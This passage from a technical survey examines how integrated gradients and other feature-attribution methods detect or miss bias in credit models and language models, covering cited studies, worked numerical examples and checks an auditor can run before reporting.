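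A separate benchmark, StereoSet, is a better test. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. Its language score is the percentage in which the model ranks meaningful sentences above nonsensical ones. Liu and colleagues obtained these results for RoBERTa:

| Neurons switched off | Stereotype score | Language score |
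|---|---|---|
| None | 62.46 | 91.70 |
| Those found by ordinary IG for either group | 53.82 | 30.61 |
| Those found by Integrated Gap Gradients | 57.43 | 91.39 |

Ordinary integrated gradients finds neurons that help the model produce a group's name at all, and switching them off ruined the model's language ability. Switching off neurons found by attributing the gap in the model's output between groups avoided most of that damage.

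The method has had mixed results on newer models. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) applied it to three models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about two people in which the correct answer is "unknown" if the text doesn't give enough information to answer.

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Loss of accuracy on general tests |
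|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 10.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 4.4 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 1.5 points |

Llama's bias fell the most, but it also lost the most accuracy, so part of its improvement could come from damage to the model. A model that picks one of the two people at random gets a bias score of about zero, just like a model that always answers "unknown".

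Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, point out that Integrated Gap Gradients compares only two groups at a time, and that neurons in early layers may have little influence on the final answer. Their method examines only the inputs to the last layer, and it works in two directions:

- Forward attribution gives the model a stereotyped word and asks it to predict the person's group. It finds neurons that make the model more certain of one group.
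- Backward attribution gives the model a group and asks it to choose a stereotyped word. It finds neurons that make the choices differ more between groups.

The backward version is closer to a name-swap audit, because it involves changing the group and looking for differences in the output. Lin and colleagues found the neurons and then held the neurons' activations at a constant value. In one test, WinoBias, the model must decide which pronoun refers to a worker such as a developer or designer. The gap is the difference in percentage points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers.

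| Method | Gap, Llama-3.1 | Gap, Llama-3.2 | Other answers, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.26 | 91.42 | 0% |
| Integrated Gap Gradients | 14.64 | 0.25 | 13.39% |
| Forward attribution | 5.06 | 18.68 | 0% |
| Backward attribution | 1.02 | 3.04 | 0% |

Integrated Gap Gradients nearly closed the gap on Llama-3.2, but 13% of the time the model then gave an answer that was neither option. On the gender questions in StereoSet, the method left Llama-3.1's stereotype score unchanged at 77.3. The forward and backward versions reduced it to 68.8 and 69.8, still well above 50, the score that would show no preference for stereotypes.

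Lin and colleagues also found a much smaller effect of Integrated Gap Gradients on BBQ than Gamboa and colleagues did. In their test, the method raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 59.0% and lowered its accuracy on questions with a clear answer by less than 2 points. The two papers used different measures, but Gamboa and colleagues probably also intervened more heavily, judging by how much general accuracy their Llama model lost.

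### Why an intervention must follow

A high attribution shows that a component contributed to an output, but not what the model will do without it. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express the model's internal activity as a large set of more interpretable features. They then used IG to find the features that contributed most to the model's answers, and set the top 100 in each layer to zero.

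The model's tasks included matching names to a race or gender, and occupations to a race, gender or level of education. Removing the features the model used to match names to races reduced its racial stereotyping of occupations by 34.2% and its accuracy on names by 2.1%. Doing the same for gender reduced stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy.

Shan and Mueller measured education bias as the distance between the model's answers and US labour statistics. Removing the attributed features increased this bias by 75.5%. Without them, the model defaulted to "Bachelor's degree" for many occupations, including counsellors, for whom it had previously favoured a master's. Removing features that only correlated with education levels reduced the bias by 30.7%.

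The attributed features apparently helped the model distinguish between occupations but also contributed to its errors. An auditor who saw only their high attributions could easily have recommended removing them. Averages can also hide harm in particular cases. The intervention on race made the model's answers less skewed for engineers and cashiers but more skewed for janitors and carpenters.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

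Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and attributing the final token to the text before it doesn't show how the model produced that reasoning. Suppose a model describes the same job history as "varied experience" for one name and "unstable employment" for another, then approves the first applicant and denies the second. If an auditor treats the written reasoning as part of the input and computes IG for "deny", the word "unstable" may get a large attribution and the name almost none, even though the name caused the model to write "unstable".

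The auditor could attribute that word too, by explaining the difference between the logits for "unstable" and "varied". Repeating this for every token in 2,000 tokens of reasoning, with 500 steps for each, would take a million gradients for a single application. The results also can't be added into one total, because completeness applies separately to each choice of token, and the choice between "unstable" and "varied" is on a different scale from the choice between "approve" and "deny".

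A simpler test is to run the model many times with each name, letting it write new reasoning each time, and compare how often it approves. The difference in approval rates includes both the name's direct effect on the decision and its effect through the reasoning. The auditor can then edit the reasoning, for instance by replacing "unstable" with "varied" while keeping the name, to see how much of the effect depends on that word.

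## Evidence on what attribution comparisons detect and miss

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Comparing attributions across groups makes sense only if they are about equally accurate for each group. An attribution is faithful if it matches how the model's output depends on its inputs, and plausible if it matches the reasons a person would give for the same decision.

Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict. Suppose a model declines an applicant mainly because of postcode, while a loan officer would have looked at the applicant's debts. An attribution that puts most of the weight on postcode is faithful, even though the officer would find it implausible. If it put most of the weight on debts instead, the officer would find it plausible, but it would misdescribe the model. Faithfulness matters more in a fairness audit, because a plausible but unfaithful attribution makes a biased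 model look reasonable.

Explanations that are less faithful for one group can also harm that group directly. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. If the explanations show this for men but list fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule the model's mistakes for men but trust them for women.

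Researchers often measure faithfulness with deletion tests like those used to compare baselines. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the words or features with the highest attributions, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.6. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else, and a smaller fall is better.

### Early results on tabular data

Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on German Credit, COMPAS and a student performance dataset, using logistic regression and a small neural network. They measured faithfulness, stability under small changes to the input, consistency across repeated runs of the same calculation, and sparsity, scored as the number of features with attributions above a threshold. Of 162 tests for a difference between two groups, 18.5% were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about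 5%. IG had the highest rate of the six methods, at 33.3%.

That figure overstates the problem for IG. Five of its nine significant differences were in sparsity, and Dai and colleagues point out that a model may really use more features for one group than for another. Only three of the nine were in faithfulness, compared with four for SHAP.

One of those three probably comes from the test itself. For logistic regression, the researchers checked whether the five features with the highest attributions also had the five largest weights. But IG multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the baseline, so its ranking can differ from the ranking of the weights even when every attribution is correct. The plain gradient showed no group difference on this test, as expected, because it is proportional to the weights in logistic regression.

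In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied methods that explain a complex model by imitating it with a simpler one, and measured how often the two models agreed. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs around one person. For a network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's linear models agreed with the network 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average.

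They also proved that these errors carry over into a fairness audit. If the simple model overestimates men's approval rate by 3 percentage points and underestimates women's by 2, its gap in favour of men is 5 points larger than the original model's.

Balagopalan and colleagues did not test IG, and their measure would have been of little use for evaluating it. SHAP showed no gap between groups when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up to the model's output by design. IG would get the same perfect result for every group because of completeness, whether or not it divided the output sensibly among the features.

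### Gender differences in language models

A larger study of text reached a different ranking of the methods. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six methods on GPT-2 and four models of the BERT family. One of these, FairBERTa, had been trained on text with many gendered words made neutral. The researchers used four sets of text:

- Two versions of GECO, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words. The model has to identify the gender, either of the whole sentence or of its subject.
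- A set of paired sentences about stereotypes, in which the model decides whether a sentence fits the stereotype.
- COMPAS records written out as text, with reoffending as the outcome.

They scored each explanation on seven measures: four of faithfulness, two of complexity and one of sensitivity to small changes in the input. Across 5,040 comparisons between male and female texts, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is small. At that size, a random text from the higher-scoring gender scores higher than a random text from the other about 56% of the time.

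| Method | Significant differences, Dai and colleagues | Significant differences with d of at least 0.2, Dhaini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 33.3% | 49% |
| SHAP | 29.6% | 59% |
| Plain gradient | 22.2% | 51.3% |
| LIME | 11.1% | 57% |
| Gradient × input | not tested | 51.1% |
| IG × input | not tested | 60% |

IG had the highest rate in the first study and the lowest in the second. However, the second study's plain IG may have left out the method's final multiplication, which Captum allows. If so, "IG × input" is the ordinary method, and IG had the highest rate in both studies.

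Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, and more than 80% of comparisons still showed a significant difference. Because GECO treats the genders symmetrically, they conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparity. This doesn't quite follow, because a network can treat the genders asymmetrically even when its training data does not. Suppose a network predicts "female" when a sentence contains a female word and "male" otherwise. Its predictions are always correct, but removing "she" from a sentence changes the prediction and removing "he" does not. Even perfectly faithful attributions would then have very different comprehensiveness scores for men and women.

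Other results fit this explanation. For a given model, the methods often agreed on which gender had the better faithfulness scores, and Dhaini and colleagues infer that the model affects the direction of the difference more than the method does. Differences were also less common when gender had less influence on the task. On the two measures that mask words partially, fewer than 40% of comparisons were significant on COMPAS, compared with over 95% on GECO.

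### Agreement with human reasons

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) measured plausibility by group using HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts in which people had highlighted the words that justified their labels. The posts target eight groups, including women, refugees and Jewish people. For each post, the researchers ranked the words by attribution and scored how close the highlighted words came to the top, with 1 as a perfect score.

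The study compared BERT and RoBERTa with a modified RoBERTa, which was also trained to predict which words people had highlighted and to prevent a second network from guessing the target group from the model's internal representation. The gap in this table is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores among the groups.

| Model | IG score | IG gap | IG gap as Cohen's d | SHAP gap | SHAP gap as Cohen's d |
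|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Modified RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The figure of 0.08 for BERT is probably too low, because the paper's average IG scores of 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees differ by 0.11. In a separate experiment, training on the highlighted words lowered RoBERTa's IG gap from 0.058 to only 0.052, hiding the target group lowered it to 0.036, and doing both lowered it to 0.030.

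These gaps do not show that IG is less faithful for refugees than for women. BERT may rely on different words from the ones people highlighted, and then a faithful attribution should differ from the highlights. The scoring may also favour some groups, because even a random ranking scores higher when people have highlighted a larger share of the words. The measured gap between the best and worst of eight groups also tends to be too large when some groups are small. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are less certain for small groups such as refugees, and that plausibility is not faithfulness.

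### Detecting biased predictions

The best evidence that attributions can detect bias comes from Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They tested 16 variants of common explanation methods on classifiers of toxic comments, covering bias by race, gender and religion. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models, one from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. For each comment, they proceeded as follows:

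1. Find the words that identify a group, such as "Black" or "Muslim". They left out comments with slurs, because a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic.
2. Compute the attributions to these words and keep the largest in absolute size. This is the reliance score.
3. Replace the words with those for another group and record how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. This is the individual unfairness of the prediction.

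They then calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness. A high correlation means that large attributions to identity words tend to occur where changing the group would change the prediction. These are some of their results for race:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| IG, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
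| IG, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion masks each word in turn and measures the change in output, while KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. "Length" and "mean" are two ways to combine the attributions across the dimensions of a word's embedding. On BERT, integrated gradients (IG) was useful when combined by length, though it was not the best method. On Qwen3-4B, no method had a correlation above 0.32.

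Even a modest correlation can be useful for screening. Wang and colleagues scored 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions for reliance, using the plain gradient combined by length, and flagged the half with the highest scores. Changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. Asking Qwen3-4B whether its own answers were biased worked much worse. It flagged only 86 predictions, and these were less unfair on average than the rest.

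Occlusion and the methods combined by length also generally did well on a second dataset of comments, and they were among the methods that did well in a separate test on the sentiment of tweets. In another test, when the researchers calculated reliance from a few pronouns but measured unfairness with a list of 222 words per gender, detection was almost as good. This is encouraging for auditors, who can rarely list every word that reveals a person's group.

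The sum of a word's signed attributions measures the word against the baseline, while the swap test measures it against another group's word. The mean's poor results on the swap test therefore don't conflict with the advice to use the sum, even though the mean is just the sum divided by the number of dimensions. Suppose that, relative to a blank, "Black" adds 0 to the logit and "white" subtracts 1. IG correctly gives "Black" a total of 0, but swapping the words changes the logit by 1. The length of its attribution vector can still be large, because positive and negative dimensions do not cancel.

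More faithful attributions were not better at detecting bias. On Qwen3-4B, IG combined by mean had higher comprehensiveness than IG combined by length (14.21 versus 12.33) but a lower correlation with unfairness (0.04 versus 0.25). Auditors therefore can't use general faithfulness scores to choose a method for detecting bias.

A small study with people had a similar result. Annotators saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated at 0.43 with measured unfairness when the explanations showed absolute values from occlusion, and at 0.12 when they showed gradient × input combined by length, although annotators found the gradient × input explanations easier to interpret. The study did not include IG, and 48 examples are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

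This evidence is limited mainly because swapping the words measures unfairness directly, without attributions. Attributions are more useful when nobody can write a realistic swap, or when there are many predictions and someone must decide which to examine first.

### Choosing and training fairer models

Attributions were much less useful for deciding which of several models was fairest. Wang and colleagues ranked models by their average reliance on identity words in a validation sample and compared the ranking with the models' unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly in the validation sample. That direct measurement ranked the larger language models perfectly. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the attributions, so reliance scores from different models are not directly comparable.

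The attributions predicted gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates no better than chance, as did the same gaps measured on validation data. A lender choosing between two credit models should not assume that the one with smaller attributions to sex or its proxies is fairer.

Attributions did help in training. The researchers added a penalty for reliance on identity words and chose its strength by balancing accuracy against fairness. Several methods reduced some kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy. The researchers tried IG only for racial bias in BERT, because it needs much more time and memory than the plain gradient. This table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, and the average unfairness under the swap test.

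| Measure | Ordinary BERT | IG penalty on the mean | IG penalty on the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The penalty greatly reduced the gap in false negatives, which are toxic comments that the model classifies as harmless, and slightly reduced individual unfairness. But the other two gaps grew, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. The values 3.34 and 3.42 are repeated for different measures, which may be an error in the paper, so the result for individual unfairness is probably the most reliable.

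IG also became worse at finding the remaining bias in models trained with gradient-based penalties, while occlusion still worked. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer used attributions in training and, if so, check the model with a different kind of method.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some conclusions never follow from an attribution alone. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a version of linearity, including IG and SHAP. This version requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

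The theorem concerns how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to some chosen amount, such as an applicant's income rising or falling by $5,000. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the model could have any of a wide variety of shapes, including ones that behave in any given way near the applicant and follow straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet this second condition.

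Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both. For example, say income is the only feature, the baseline is $20,000 with a score of 0, and the applicant earns $60,000. By completeness, income's attribution equals the applicant's score.

| How the score changes as income rises from $20,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning $5,000 more |
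|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.025 per $1,000 throughout | 1 | +0.125 |
| Rises by 0.05 per $1,000 up to $40,000, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Rises by 0.05 per $1,000 up to $50,000, then falls at the same rate | 1 | −0.25 |
| Rises by 0.025 per $1,000 up to $40,000, then falls at the same rate | 0 | −0.125 |

A raise may help, do nothing or hurt when income has an attribution of 1, and the score may still depend on income even if the attribution is 0. A lender could, for example, use the first formula for men and the second for women. If the auditor gave each applicant a baseline with their own coded sex, a man and a woman who both earn $60,000 would have the same income attribution, even though only the man would benefit from a raise.

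Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. In the worst case among models of the assumed kind, the test is right no more often than random guessing. Attributions can still be informative for some trained models, as shown by the correlations that Wang and colleagues found.

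Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on eight datasets, five of them tabular. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if small changes in the feature would affect the output at all. IG and SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

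IG failed to predict the direction partly because the test treated a higher attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, while one of the two baselines was the average of the data. In a linear model whose score rises with income, anyone who earns less than the average gets a negative attribution to income, although earning more would increase their score. Dividing the attribution by the difference between the person's income and the average gives the average gradient, which has the right sign. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids these misleading signs, and IG generally did better with it.

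Dividing does not solve the problem for curved functions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x, where a varies at random from model to model. For example, suppose n = 2, the input is 1, and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The gradient at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. If a has a standard normal distribution, the gradient and attribution have opposite signs about 30% of the time. Using a single baseline of 0.8 instead reduces this to about 2%.

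The theorem does not affect completeness. A nonzero attribution still shows that the output depends on the feature somewhere along the path, though perhaps not near the applicant's own input values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing a feature many times and rerunning the model to learn how the score behaves near an applicant's actual values. Suppose a score cannot change by more than 0.05 per $1,000 of income, and an auditor wants to find any effect of at least 0.1 within a $20,000 range. An effect that large must show up over a stretch about $4,000 wide, so testing one random income in that range has a 20% chance of finding it, and testing twenty has a 99% chance. The number of runs grows quickly if the auditor varies many features together, but varying one at a time for two groups takes little computation in a credit model.

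More recently, Popoola and Sheppard have made a broader claim, that methods applied after training cannot certify procedural fairness at all. They define fair explanations by the condition

P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b)

where E(X) is a person's explanation, S is any set of possible explanations, X_rel is the features relevant to the task, and a and b are two groups. In words, people with the same relevant features should get the same range of explanations whatever their group. Popoola and Sheppard argue that data alone cannot establish this without assumptions about cause and effect.

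This is a convincing warning against certificates based on attributions, but it seems too pessimistic about what an auditor with access to the model can learn. The auditor can change an input and rerun the model to see directly how it responds. The auditor needs causal assumptions to say what else about a real person would change with that input, such as whether someone of a different race would also have had a different postcode.

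### Correlated features and concealed bias

Proxies can cause false alarms because a network can use correlated features in ways that cancel out. Suppose a lender's data includes an index of postcode and an index of local land value, which are equal for every real applicant. A network might learn

score = income + 2 × postcode − 2 × land value

Training would not correct this, because the last two terms cancel for everyone in the data. With a baseline of 0, if postcode averages 1 in one group and 0 in another, its average attributions are 2 and 0. An auditor who looked only at postcode would report a gap of 2 logits, although no real applicant's score depends on where they live. Summing the attributions for postcode and land value removes the gap, so it helps to examine strongly correlated features together.

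Bias can also be hard to detect when it is spread across many proxy features. If each of 20 features contributes a gap of 0.05 logits in the same direction, the total gap is 1 logit, enough to move an applicant from a 50% chance of approval to 73%. An auditor who ignored gaps below 0.1 logits in individual features would miss this. Adding up the gaps would reveal the difference, but not whether the 20 features are legitimate reasons for it.

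Balagopalan and colleagues provide some evidence that proxies matter in real data. In all four of their datasets, a model could predict people's sex or race from the other features much better than chance. When they limited the data on intensive-care patients to ten features that carried almost no information about sex, gaps in how often the simple models agreed with the complex one fell from between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points to between 0 and 0.6.

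This is only weak evidence that proxies make explanations less equal. The new model used ten features instead of 49 and rarely predicted a death, so it may have been easier to imitate for all patients. Gaps of up to 6.6 percentage points also remained on a measure of how well the simple models ranked patients by risk. The experiment tested the accuracy of explanations, so it does not show how often proxies cause auditors to report nonexistent bias or miss real bias.

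In text, dialect can act as a proxy for a demographic group. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found hate-speech classifiers to be biased against African-American English. Their reliance score would miss this bias because it counts only words on a list of identity terms. Their swap test would also miss it, because replacing "Black" with "white" leaves the rest of the comment in the same dialect. The high correlations they report therefore apply to bias triggered by identity words, and may not extend to bias triggered by the way people write.

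Developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations hide bias. So if a lender reports no gap between groups in its own model's attributions, that is weak evidence that the model is fair.

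## Checking an audit before reporting it

An auditor can follow every step correctly and still miss a double standard. In this constructed example, the right answer is known in advance. A lender's score is

score = income × (1 − 0.5g) + history × (1 + 0.5g)

where history measures the applicant's credit history, and g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. In group 0, each unit of income adds 1 to the score, and so does each unit of history. In group 1, a unit of income adds only 0.5 and a unit of history adds 1.5. An applicant with an income of 2 and a history of 2 scores 4 in either group. But income and history contribute 2 and 2 to that score in group 0, and 1 and 3 in group 1.

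Suppose the auditor computes IG with income and history at 0 in the baseline, and tries three baseline values for g.

| Value of g in the baseline | Group 0: income, history | Group 1: income, history | Attribution to g, either applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.75, 2.25 | 1.25, 2.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| True contributions | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | |

The attribution to g is zero in every row, although the model uses g. Raising g lowers the weight the model gives income and raises the weight it gives history by the same amount. Income and history are equal everywhere on this path, so the two effects cancel and the gradient for g is always zero. Other applicants would get a nonzero attribution. With a baseline of g = 0, a group 1 applicant with an income of 3 and a history of 1 gets −0.5 for g, and one with an income of 1 and a history of 3 gets +0.5.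 The mean over these two applicants is again zero.

The gap in income attributions is 0.5 in every row, half the true gap of 1. g changes along the path for at least one of the two applicants, so the average gradients mix the two groups' rules. An auditor who stopped here would report that group membership has no influence and that income matters slightly less in group 1.

### Models with planted discrimination

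An auditor can test what an audit detects by running all of it on models whose treatment of the groups is known. The auditor keeps the lender's applicants but generates artificial outcomes from a rule that ignores group, then trains a copy of the lender's network on them. The auditor trains a second copy on outcomes from a rule that discriminates by a chosen amount. A sound audit finds a gap near zero in the first copy and a gap near the chosen amount in the second.

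The constructed example shows why it helps to plant effects of several strengths. The auditor replaces the 0.5 in the lender's formula with an adjustable number c and uses a baseline of 0 for all three features.

| Planted strength c | True gap in income contributions | Gap found by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This audit raises no false alarms, but it always measures the gap at half its true size. If it also had random error of about 0.2, it would often miss a true gap of 0.4.

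Wang ran a test of this kind on a synthetic dataset and eight real ones. The fair models used only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and the unfair ones favoured one group. The metric, a p-value, flagged every unfair model, with values of 0.012 on Adult Income and at most 0.001 on the other datasets. But the researchers had used SHAP attributions to the protected attribute to confirm that these models were unfair, and the metric also used SHAP, so both would have missed a double standard that SHAP cannot detect.

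Another of Wang's experiments avoids this circularity. The researchers built logistic regressions and set the weight on the protected attribute by hand, using 50 values from 0 to 0.4 on Adult Income. The metric fell steadily as the weight rose. This is better evidence, although a logistic regression is much simpler than the networks auditors usually need to explain.

Training on biased data does not guarantee a biased model. Ordinary training on COMPAS and a dataset of law students did not produce a clearly unfair model, so Wang's team changed the training objective to reward unequal rates of positive predictions between groups. An auditor should therefore confirm that each copy has learned the planted rule, preferably by changing its inputs and checking how the score responds.

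Some of the planted discrimination should work through a proxy for the protected attribute. Wang's synthetic data contained such a proxy, and a feature-by-feature version of the test flagged both the proxy and the attribute in all ten runs. On the Adult Income dataset, it flagged sex and relationship status in every run, but the other features it flagged varied.

### Control pairs from the same group

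Matched people are never identical, so their attributions differ even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. To measure how much, the auditor can match people within each group and compute the same statistic. A double standard between groups cannot affect these pairs. In the constructed example, suppose each pair contains one person with an income of 2 and another with an income of 2.3, and the baseline is 0 for every feature.

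| Pair | Difference in income attributions |
|---|---|
| Both in group 0 | 0.30 |
| Both in group 1 | 0.23 |
| One from each group, group 1 member earns more | 0.28 |
| One from each group, group 1 member earns less | 0.80 |

The pairs from different groups differ by 0.54 on average and the control pairs by 0.26, so something beyond imperfect matching separates the groups. Under a rule that gave income a weight of 1 for everyone, all four differences would be 0.30. A single pair proves little, since the difference in the third row is smaller than the difference in one of the control pairs.

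The control works only if its within-group matches are about as close as the matches between groups. If one group has 9,000 members and the other has 1,000, a person in the larger group will usually have a closer match in that group than in the smaller one. Drawing the same number of candidates at random from each group reduces this problem, but the auditor should still compare the average distances for the two kinds of match.

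Wang shows that the size of the candidate pool affects the score. For a fair model on German Credit, choosing matches from 200 people gave a score of 0.525 and an average distance of 2.77, while choosing from all 1,000 gave the same model a score of 0.708 and an average distance of 2.33. Wang recommends at least 1,000 candidates, though the number needed probably grows with the number of features.

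Popoola and Sheppard placed 38.9% of people in their synthetic data in the hidden-bias regime. Control pairs from the same group would have been especially useful here, because a similar percentage among them would have pointed to imperfect matching.

### Shuffled group labels

Shuffling the group labels shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. The auditor keeps every attribution as it is, randomly reassigns the labels used in the comparison, and recalculates the gap, perhaps 1,000 times. The value of g that the model receives must stay the same, because changing it would change the scores. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

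With matched pairs, the auditor should shuffle within each pair by randomly swapping which member counts as group 0. This keeps similar people together, so it should avoid the problem that made Wang's p-values for fair models cluster near 1. It also shows when there are too few pairs to produce a small p-value. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements. Even if all five gaps point the same way, 2 of the 32 arrangements are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 6.25%. With six pairs, it can fall to 3.1%.

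A shuffling test does not show why a gap exists. If the groups are unmatched, a gap that comes only from differences in income will easily pass the test, given enough people.

Another test, from Mougan and colleagues, trains a second model to predict people's group from their attributions. Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), calls it the Equal Treatment Inspector. The test leaves out the attribution to the protected attribute, and the auditor can explain the second model to see which of the other attributions it used to predict the group. In the constructed example, income and history attributions of (2, 2) and (1.5, 2.5) would separate the two applicants, even though both have a zero for g. Applying the test to matched people would be a useful way to find a difference that no single average shows.

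### Several baselines

An auditor who tries several defensible baselines should report the range of gaps between groups, not an average. The gap passes this check if its sign stays the same and its size stays roughly the same across baselines. Otherwise, the finding depends on the choice of baseline, and another auditor could reasonably have chosen a different one.

In the constructed example, all three baselines for g give an income gap of 0.5, half the correct value of 1. Agreement between baselines is reassuring only if they don't share the same flaw, and here all three mix the two rules. Giving each applicant a baseline with their own value of g removes the mixing, and the gap becomes 1.

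The gap also depends on the baseline income. With a shared baseline of g = 0, raising the baseline income from 0 to 1 lowers the gap to 0.25. The gap is 0 at a baseline income of 2 and −0.25 at 3. The average gradients for income stay at 1 and 0.75 for all of these baselines, so it is worth reporting them next to the attributions. Changing the baseline can also reveal the hidden use of g. With a baseline income of 1 and a baseline history of 0, income and history are no longer equal along the path, and g gets an attribution of −0.25 for the group 1 applicant.

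### A second attribution method

Running a second method can catch programming errors and findings that depend on one method's assumptions. An audit usually passes this check if both methods agree on the direction and rough size of the gap. But two methods can share an assumption and produce the same error. For the group 1 applicant, with a baseline of 0 for every feature, Shapley–Shubik and IG both give 1.5 to income, 2.5 to history and 0 to g, because both split the interaction between income and group equally. Multiplying each gradient at the applicant's own values by the feature's value gives 1, 3 and 0. This recovers the true contributions of income and history, but it also fails to show the role of g.

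Wang compared SHAP, gradient × input and IG on the logistic regressions with hand-set weights, and the resulting fairness scores had correlations close to 1. This is expected, because all three methods give the same attributions for a linear score if they use the average applicant as the reference. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the methods would agree on a neural network. However, IG is quick to add as a check. It took an average of 0.25 seconds per evaluation, compared with 85 seconds for SHAP.

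Disagreement is common and need not mean that either method is faulty. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They suggest investigating in this order:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way.
2. Compare their baselines and what each method treats as an absent feature.
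3. Rerun each method with more steps or samples to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks do not explain the difference.

### Direct changes to inputs

The simplest and most informative check on the constructed model is to change one input at a time and rerun it, here for the applicants with an income of 2 and a history of 2.

| Change | Effect on score, group 0 | Effect on score, group 1 |
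|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Raise history by 1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Switch g | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show both the double standard, without any attributions, and the error in the IG results. With a baseline of g = 0, the average gradient for the group 1 applicant's income is 0.75, which implies that one more unit of income would add 0.75 to the score, but it adds only 0.5. With the applicant's own g in the baseline, the average gradient is 0.5, which matches the change in the score.

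Switching g does nothing for these applicants, so an auditor who tested only them would miss its influence again. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a history of 1, switching g from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 4 to 3. For one with an income of 1 and a history of 3, it raises the score from 4 to 5. Because the effect varies, the auditor should test many different applicants. The two changes above average zero, so the auditor should report the average and largest absolute changes. If a model ignores g, the change is zero for every applicant.

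A measure called infidelity turns this comparison into a number. In the notation that Sarpong and Commey use, it is

E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

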